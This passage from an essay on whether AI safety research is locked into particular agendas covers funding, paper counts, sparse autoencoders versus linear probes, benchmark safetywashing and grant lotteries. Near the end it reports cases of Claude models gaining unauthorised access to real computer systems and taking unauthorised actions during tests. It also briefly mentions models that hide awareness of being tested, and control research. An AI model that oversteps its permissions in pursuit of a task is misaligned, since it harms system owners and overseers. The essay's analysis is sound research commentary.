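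Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid one such conflict of interest. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies to advance its aims, the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so Coefficient Giving gains nothing if the policy work it funds makes those companies more valuable.

### What conferences publish

If funders determined what everyone studied, published research should reflect their priorities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the largest recent count, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. On a second pass, it removed papers where safety or ethics was only a side issue and assigned each remaining paper a main topic.

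Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, slightly more than the 1,213 ethics papers that year. Three topics made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years.

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
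| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Robustness to attack, safeguards, human oversight, and tests for harmful output | 455 | 20.9% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 81 | 3.7% |

A falling share doesn't always mean that researchers have left a topic. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers on it went from six to about eight. Its share fell because the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282. Older approaches to AI similarly didn't grow with the field after 2012, by Koch and Peterson's count.

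About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% studied people, and even fewer looked at AI systems in use. These figures fit the idea that researchers prefer work with a clear score, but they are weak evidence for it. Nearly all the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, where automated scores are normal, while a third of the ethics papers appeared at specialist ethics venues. Silva and Oduro did not measure how often ordinary machine learning papers use such metrics, so safety papers may use them no more often than the rest of their field.

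The definition of safety also affects the results. Silva and Oduro limited it to highly capable systems and to risks such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classified most work on the reliability of narrower systems separately. But they counted interpretability research as safety if it gave general insight into how models work, even if it used toy models. A stricter rule would have made interpretability, the largest topic, smaller.

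The count leaves out preprints, workshops, journals, company reports, and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. AI companies and nonprofits publish much of their work on control and dangerous capabilities outside the main conference programmes, so the 28 papers are a poor measure of how much of it exists. The count also assigns each paper only one main topic. A red-teaming paper about biological weapons could be counted only as red-teaming, so more than 28 papers may have dealt with catastrophic risk.

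Labelling errors are another source of uncertainty. When a second language model labelled whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper, its labels matched the first model's on 85% of papers. About 72% would have matched by chance, because both models labelled most papers "yes". One of the researchers reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's label in 96 cases, or 73%. Nobody checked the labels on which the models agreed, where both might have made the same mistakes. The models put 85% of papers in the same broad topic group, so the 72% figure for topics could be off by several percentage points, but the three leading topics would probably stay in front.

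### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Silva and Oduro's main argument is about whose harm counts. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. No safety paper named Black communities. These results partly follow from the definitions, since papers on social bias were normally classified as ethics. The words researchers used are a better test, because they can be compared however a paper was classified. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

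Some of the other papers in that group found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the researchers presented them as ethics issues. The harms were still studied, but the example shows how a field's name affects which failures people consider its problem.

The two groups also tend to have different authors. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who had written papers together, using 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, more than in networks where they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the groups, so contact between them depends on relatively few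 people.

The split is less complete than the 83% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that matched keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialities, such as vision and language, which may be just as separate. And they used "safety" much more broadly than Silva and Oduro did. Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in its safety class, out of the 1,882 that also appear in the newer data.

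The field's culture may help explain why separate funders and researchers often agree. According to Silva and Oduro, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share methods, funding networks and a concern with long-term and catastrophic risks. People also move between its institutions. For example, the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and the head of AISTOF sits on the Schmidt programme's advisory board. A small field needs experienced people, and they may agree because they have seen the same evidence. But if they also learned from one another what good research looks like, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent funders would be.

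### Why the papers don't match the worries

Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal opened by citing AI systems that outperform experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens and show signs of deceptive behaviour. Coefficient Giving has paid for tests of models' biological and hacking abilities. It also supports Redwood Research, which pioneered the study of control, meaning safety measures that work even if a model tries to get around them. Yet Silva and Oduro found one paper mainly about biological risk, two about control and 14 about scheming and deception.

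Part of the mismatch comes from where researchers publish. A quick report may help a nonprofit influence an AI company or a government more than a conference paper would, and details of biological risks can be too dangerous to publish. Some of the funding is also too recent to have had much effect on papers published by the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

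Many conference authors also don't depend on these funders. A university researcher can study interpretability or red-teaming with an open model and modest computing power, and reviewers already know how to judge the results. Research on control has had fewer established tests, and a biological risk study may need specialist partners and secure facilities. Researchers could therefore concentrate on the three leading topics even if no safety funder had asked them to.

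The mismatch is evidence against the simplest worry about funders, that one donor's priorities become everyone's. But conference papers are a poor place to look for Coefficient Giving's influence, because it should be strongest in the nonprofits that depend on its grants, and much of their work never appears in a main conference programme.

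## What do these mechanisms predict for AI safety, and do the predictions hold?

Counts of grants and papers can show that a topic in AI safety is popular, but not whether it would have become popular anyway. What happens after a change, such as a funder leaving or a favoured method failing a test, is more informative. If AI safety research is prone to lock-in, at least four predictions should come true.

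| Prediction | Why it should happen | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas that produce scores quickly outgrow agendas that don't | Funders, reviewers and newcomers can easily compare scores | Agendas without quick scores grow as fast when their money and results are similar |
| A topic shrinks when its main funder leaves, whatever its results | With so few funders, nobody replaces the money | The topic keeps its researchers, or shrinks only if its results were poor |
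| Negative results are slow to change what people work on | Researchers conform, and senior ones favour their own approach | Most people change direction within a year or two |
| Training programmes reproduce the popular agendas | Students learn their supervisors' methods | Former trainees spread over more topics than the field as a whole |

Only the prediction about negative results has had a serious test. The test comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where a popular tool did badly in 2025. One leading team immediately stopped most of its work on developing the tool, but many other researchers kept working on it.

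### More concepts than neurons

Finding the part of a model that represents deception would help us tell whether the model is trying to deceive someone. A single neuron's activation (the number it puts out) is easy to record, which makes neurons the obvious place to look, but many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The most famous one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

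The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations across several neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could store three concepts by representing A as the activations (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). The network can measure how much of a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so a network that ignores negative results detects only A.

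If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept measures only 0.5. So the scheme works best when few concepts are present at once. Someone looking only at the first neuron would see it react to all three concepts. Larger networks have room for far more concepts, since two random patterns across 4,096 neurons typically overlap by less than 2%.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the quantity that an SAE usually learns to minimise, which in words is

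loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × penalty for active features

In a simple version, an SAE minimizes its squared error plus λ times the number of active features. Suppose the error is 0.10 with one feature and 0.04 with two. If λ is 0.05, the total is lower with two features (0.14 against 0.15), but if λ is 0.08, it is lower with one (0.18 against 0.20). The number of concepts an SAE finds therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. People or language models then try to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it.

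### How sparse autoencoders became popular

In 2022, Anthropic researchers showed that small neural networks can store concepts in superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit to study, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find clearer features in a small language model. The result reached people well outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained it at length to lay readers and joked that the company claimed to have "gazed inside an AI and seen its soul". In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained SAEs on much larger models, and DeepMind released a free collection of its SAEs.

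Publications on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's computations step by step, increased at the same time. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found three in the Scopus database for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024. Neither count separates SAEs from other methods, and both miss the blog posts and company web pages where much of this work appears.

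Part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was that researchers could score them on how well they reconstructed a model's activations from few features. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, said the team had "pretty mediocre metrics" in the first half of 2024. The metrics still gave the team a number to improve, but Nanda doesn't think the team learned much in those months.

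Researchers also knew early on that the scores could mislead. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many outsiders didn't realise this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's main SAE paper, basically agreed, and Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality. This open discussion was much healthier than the literature on beta amyloid in muscle.

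### The negative results of 2025

In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that SAE features did not reliably help to detect whether a model's activations contained a particular piece of information. It also remarked that there were surprisingly few negative results on SAEs. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers explained that promising results kept disappearing when they compared SAEs with strong alternatives. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win", and that preference makes their negative result more believable.

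A month later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar test, in which they tried to detect prompts from users with a harmful purpose. Their baseline was a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, as the perceptron's output unit did. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

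The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also got worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE seemed to be discarding relevant information.

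SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant details, such as ending in brackets. The team removed those differences before the comparison, which slightly favoured the linear probes because they might otherwise have learned the wrong cue. The task may also have suited SAEs poorly, because classifying with labelled examples doesn't require understanding. SAEs might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues accepted that no single negative result was decisive, but they thought a real breakthrough should have beaten simpler methods somewhere by then. They cited other groups' failures at probing, steering models and removing knowledge from them.

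### Did anyone change direction?

The DeepMind team said in the same post that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. By December 2025, it had given up its larger aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it said it would work directly on safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped. Surgeons, by comparison, were still doing mostly radical mastectomies seven years after Crile's evidence against them.

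The careers of the researchers who published the unfavourable results don't seem to have suffered either. Subhash Kantamneni, the February study's first author, moved to Anthropic, and co-author Josh Engels joined the DeepMind team. Akerlof and Michaillat's model predicts that such researchers' careers will suffer when senior researchers are strongly biased towards their own approach.

Kantamneni then helped develop a replacement, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The design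 is close to an SAE's, with a written description instead of a list of features. Like an SAE's, its training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true explanations, so researchers could repeat the mistake they made with SAEs. This time, though, they confirmed their findings with other methods and showed that the tool was better than alternatives at finding a model's hidden faults.

Outside the leading teams, SAE research continued. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, some from as late as September 2026. In one comparison they describe, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method that works directly on the activations scored 84.5, and an SAE version scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying a simple probe first when the target is known, and using SAEs mainly for open-ended exploration.

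It is hard to say whether this counts as slowness. Some of the newer studies looked for the causes of SAEs' failures or tried to fix them, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. Others were probably under way before the negative results came out. The prediction about negative results failed for at least one leading team, but it remains open for the wider field because nobody has counted how many people worked on SAEs before and after March 2025.

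### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the case for SAEs on different grounds, arguing that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its information across neurons for dogs, and they presented it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from those neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

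Researchers had more evidence for this widely accepted idea than one misread example, so it is not a good case of a citation cascade. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata blames weak tools for those results. With better tools, and with positive and negative activations counted separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, appear to have one main job. Another 7% or so appear to have two related jobs.

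These percentages come from preliminary checks, and they depend on the cutoff below which researchers ignore activations and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single idea growing, but a stricter judge might count two jobs.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's calculations. One neuron responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but adds the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

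Others think the revival goes too far. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that a model needs only a small share of its neurons to process each word or part of a word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation with 20 times as many neurons may be harder to follow, even if each neuron is clear.

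In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position. Linsefors expects superposition in the running total that each layer reads and adds to, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much noise. If that is right, SAE researchers had a real problem to solve, but the field was still wrong to neglect neurons.

Neuron-based interpretability is a plausible example of a method that a young field abandoned after poor early results, as in Zollman's model. Researchers learned little more about neurons once most of them had switched to SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the method that had outperformed SAEs. Neurons have the advantage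 of needing no labels or extra training.

### New tools, old framing?

On 3 December 2026, the Anthropic team that had made SAEs famous announced new priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't express and finding out why models misbehave.

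Arguably, only the tools have changed. SAEs, natural language autoencoders and neurons are all used to look inside a model, and interpretability was still the largest safety topic at the main conferences in 2025. The negative results did not lead any of these teams to ask publicly whether they should leave interpretability for other work, such as control or better security.

This understates the change, because a framing also includes a standard for which results count. Both companies' teams now judge success mainly by practical usefulness rather than by a complete explanation of the network. The linear probe's victory would have been irrelevant under the old standard, since a probe reveals almost nothing about how a model works. The belief that reading a model's internals deserves a large share of safety research hasn't changed. The evidence against SAEs doesn't refute it, because linear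 probes also read a model's internals, and they worked very well.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Nanda's account of 2024 supports the prediction that researchers are drawn to work that can be scored quickly. A larger worry is that the scores might measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

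They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They then combined the results into one capability score, choosing the weights that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

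correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
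| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

Ren and colleagues note that the capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A fairer comparison is with the tests' correlation with their own combined score. That score accounts for 71% of the variation, so the typical correlation is the square root of 0.71, or about 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to this, so by this measure they look much like ordinary capability tests. A company could improve its results on them by training a larger model and present that as progress on safety. The negative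 correlations are more worrying in another way, because more capable models did worse on those tests.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is irrelevant to safety, because more capable models may be safer in some respects. A model that gets fewer facts wrong, for example, is presumably better for its users. The comparison is also unfair to research on supervising AI, because researchers often use GPQA to test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that has more expertise than they have, and a model's own score is weak evidence of that. But the study's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had also led the work on ETHICS, so this is not a case of one school attacking its rivals' tests.

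Newer evidence on SAEs points to a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. A researcher who looked only at how much variation a design accounted for could have improved that figure for years without recovering many more of the true features.

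None of this measures whether agendas that can score new ideas quickly grow faster. Silva and Oduro's figures fit the prediction, because agent foundations, which has no standard score, hardly grew between 2020 and 2025 while safety research as a whole multiplied. That could also be because it had fewer promising results. A proper test would compare growth among agendas that had similar budgets and early results but differed in how soon a new idea gets a score. DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs while it could still improve its score, so a score can attract researchers without locking them in.

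### Two predictions without data

Nobody has published data that could show whether a topic shrinks when its main funder leaves. Good Ventures' decision to stop funding work on digital sentience and groups linked to the rationalist community would make a good test, because the decision may have had little to do with the results of either. Researchers would need to count the people working on each topic before the decision and two years after it, and compare the change with that in similar topics that kept their funding. They would also need to account for replacement funders, because a topic could survive on their money even if losing a main funder is harmful. Its survival would show only that the field has enough other funders.

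There are no adequate data on training programmes either. A proper test would need records of what applicants wanted to study, what their mentors worked on, and what the trainees were doing a few years later. Shone's fellowship project with Dunlap is only one example, and it is ambiguous. They questioned a standard assumption in interpretability, which counts against the prediction, but they published a month after Cammarata's essay made neurons fashionable again, so they may have been following a new trend.

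### Other explanations

Some agendas may be popular simply because they are the most tractable. A linear probe, for example, takes little compute to train and is useful straight away. If tractability is the main reason, neglected agendas should stay small even when someone offers them money and a good test, whereas they should grow if the reason is lock-in. Funders could find out by supporting a few neglected agendas chosen at random from a list of credible ones.

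AI companies' needs may also matter more than philanthropy. The most important decisions about SAEs came from teams inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which don't depend on grants. Lindsey gives practical reasons for Anthropic's change, including the need to explain its models' misbehaviour to the public. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A company can drop a weak method quickly because it wants something that works, but it could drop a promising method just as quickly if that method won't help its next product.

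Finally, AI may change too fast for any agenda to stay dominant for long. Until recently, researchers could learn a lot about a model's plans by reading the reasoning it wrote out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes tools for examining the model's internals more urgent. AI agents have also reduced the work needed to test unfashionable ideas. Tigges and colleagues used them to write and check descriptions of neurons, which would once have taken a large team. Such rapid change can free a field from an old method, but it can also end a promising line of research before anyone has tested it properly.

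### Is the fear of losing control locked in?

Some critics dispute a more basic assumption of much AI safety research, that the greatest danger is loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human intentions and people can't stop them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is better understood as a normal technology, which will spread slowly enough for people to manage its risks by familiar means. Critics in AI ethics say the focus on catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms. Even within AI safety, Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "highly discursive, top-down, and intuition-driven".

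The critics are right that this framing attracted money before there was much direct evidence for it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) in 2019, when it was setting up a team to examine the beliefs behind its priorities. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The funder deserves credit for investigating its assumptions and publishing the results. But the investigators worked for an organisation that already took the danger seriously, and people who doubted the danger were less likely to apply.

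Defenders can now point to real incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had internet access because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment. In a fourth case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

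These incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. They are weaker evidence for its most extreme form, because the models were trying to complete a test, not to gain lasting power, and Anthropic and the Institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could reasonably describe the incidents as security failures and call for better security. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such failures will become harder to contain as models improve.

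That makes the framing difficult to test on today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. His position is coherent, since a more capable system could fail in ways that a weaker one can't. But it also means that good behaviour today hardly counts against the theory, while bad behaviour counts in its favour. Similarly, detecting gravitational waves from cosmic inflation would support the theory of inflation, but failing to detect them would hardly count against it.

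## What can keep rival hypotheses alive, and at what cost?

A field that can't yet test its leading idea properly can still pay some people to work on rival ideas. This takes time and money, and most of the rivals will fail. The most practical remedies work through funders, who can reserve part of their budget for unpopular ideas without asking anyone to reason badly or ignore evidence. There is some evidence that such funding leads to more unusual research, but much less that it has ever led a field to abandon a mistaken consensus.

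### Which kinds of diversity are worth encouraging?

In models like Zollman's, groups often do better when their members hear less from one another, cling to their opinions, mildly favour evidence for what they already believe, or distrust outsiders. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, asked which of these anyone should try to encourage. All of them delay agreement, so bad theories survive longer as well as good ones. If the delay is too long, the group can split into camps that never agree.

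Wu and O'Connor advise against limiting communication, because it would slow research on easy problems for little benefit and conflict with the norm that scientists share their results. They make an exception for temporary isolation. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately before comparing results, so one team's mistake could not spread to the others. However, the purpose was to check a result rather than to protect a rival theory. Wu and O'Connor also advise against encouraging stubbornness. A little stubbornness helps in the models, but nobody knows how to produce the right amount in real people, and scientists who refuse to accept good evidence can damage public trust.

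Wu and O'Connor mainly recommend that funders coordinate who works on what. A gambler facing several slot machines can do well by mostly playing the one that looks best and occasionally trying the others. A field could do the same if, say, 90 laboratories worked on the leading approach, 10 worked on rivals, and all of them published their results. Nobody would have to believe in a rival approach to work on it. Because changing topic is expensive for many laboratories, Wu and O'Connor suggest long grants for researchers already working on less popular approaches. They also suggest compensating these researchers because they are less likely to make a discovery they can take credit for.

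This plan requires someone to know which rivals are credible, and experts often disagree about that. A single central funder could also impose its mistakes on everyone. Where there are several funders, Wu and O'Connor would like them to coordinate, so that if one spends everything on one topic, the others can fund different topics.

They also recommend requiring companies to share their research, perhaps after a delay so that companies still have a reason to do the research. In Wu's simulations, scientists who read everyone else's results but kept their own private were more likely to reach the truth. The others had less evidence, so they spent longer testing different options, and only the secretive group got the full benefit of that testing. They further recommend promoting the work of researchers whom the mainstream tends to ignore, since those researchers may have learned from evidence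 that the mainstream has missed. Both ideas are sensible, but the case for them as remedies for lock-in rests mostly on simulations.

### Drawing lots for grants

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. Wu and O'Connor think partial lotteries are most useful when getting the right answer matters more than getting it quickly, and when experts legitimately disagree about which approaches are promising. They also suggest weighting the draw. For example, a funder could give each proposal from the leading approach three tickets and each proposal from a rival approach one.

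New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. The grants make up only about 2% of its annual funding, according to the press report *They Wanted Research Funding, So They Entered the Lottery*. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven winning projects from the latest round, including one on preventing HIV. Because a lottery chooses winners at random, comparing them with losers can also show whether grants work. Researchers at HERC, a health economics centre in Oxford, followed 88 people in the New Zealand scheme for an average of 3.8 years, but could not tell whether funding had changed their output.

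The Swiss National Science Foundation combined a lottery with a statistical ranking in 2022, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*. The method estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty in that rank, and uses the lottery only for proposals too close to the funding cutoff to separate. Drawing lots is fairer than pretending to know which of these proposals is better, but it can't help an unpopular idea that reviewers rank well below the cutoff.

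The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a larger trial in 2022 and has extended it to 2028. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, while their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. If their success rate relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16%. So nearly all of the increase came from who applied rather than from how the Academy chose among them.

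The lottery may have encouraged those applications. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships that had no lottery. They found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The drawback is greater competition for the money. Applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round, so if the number of awards stayed the same, each applicant's chance of winning fell by nearly half. None of these figures measures whether the winners study different hypotheses.

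From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation used both a jury and a lottery to select proposals. In each round, the jury chose the best 15 to 20, and the Foundation then drew the same number from all those the jury considered good enough. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the Foundation, that women's share of awards rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applications. About 60% of projects led to publications, whether the jury or the lottery had chosen them. This offers some reassurance about quality, but publication is a low standard for a scheme meant to find breakthroughs.

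The most detailed evidence on novelty comes from Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives researchers up to €175,000 for two years to try risky ideas. Reviewers don't see applicants' names, and the programme funds some proposals outright and chooses others by lottery. An evaluation commissioned by the Austrian Science Fund, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), found that after the award, winners' papers combined fields in more unusual ways than those of unsuccessful applicants. Winners' citation scores also varied more than those of researchers with ordinary Austrian grants (standard deviation 3.0 versus 2.5), as one would expect if winners were taking bigger risks.

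It is less clear that the lottery was responsible. Applicants whose earlier papers were one standard deviation more novel were 2 percentage points less likely to win funding outside the lottery, but 10.5 points more likely to win it inside. A fair draw can remove a penalty for novelty, bringing the difference to zero, but it can't favour novelty, so the apparent advantage is probably luck in a small sample. Vingre and colleagues call the lottery results only indicative because so few proposals reached the draw.

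A survey of applicants suggests that the programme's instructions mattered too. Of those whose proposals won outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those whom reviewers rejected. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the differences may not be reliable. Still, reviewers seem able to choose risky work if the funder asks for it and sets aside money it is prepared to lose.

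In Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, about a quarter of winners said they had not achieved their original aims, though most reported no difficulty publishing their results. Some of the failed projects led to new methods or collaborations. This is a good return on the funding if researchers still need to find out which neglected ideas are worth pursuing, but a poor one if they already know.

Roumbanis objects that partial lotteries keep the main faults of grant competitions, because researchers still spend time on proposals that mostly fail and biased experts still decide who gets into the draw. He would prefer a pure lottery and much more block funding. A German scheme kept peer review but held the lottery first. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) reports that this raised women's chance of success by almost a quarter.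 The order matters for lock-in because reviewers can still reject an unpopular idea after it wins the draw.

### Funding people instead of projects

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant, put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. If the project had failed, he would probably have lost his funding.

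*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether scientists take more such risks when a funder supports them for longer and lets them change direction. It compared 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended on ordinary grants. Most HHMI appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review kept some funding for two more years.

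Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the top 1% by citations, after adjusting for differences between the HHMI scientists and the comparison group. The HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords. Their output exceeded the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that judged them after three years would have seen no benefit.

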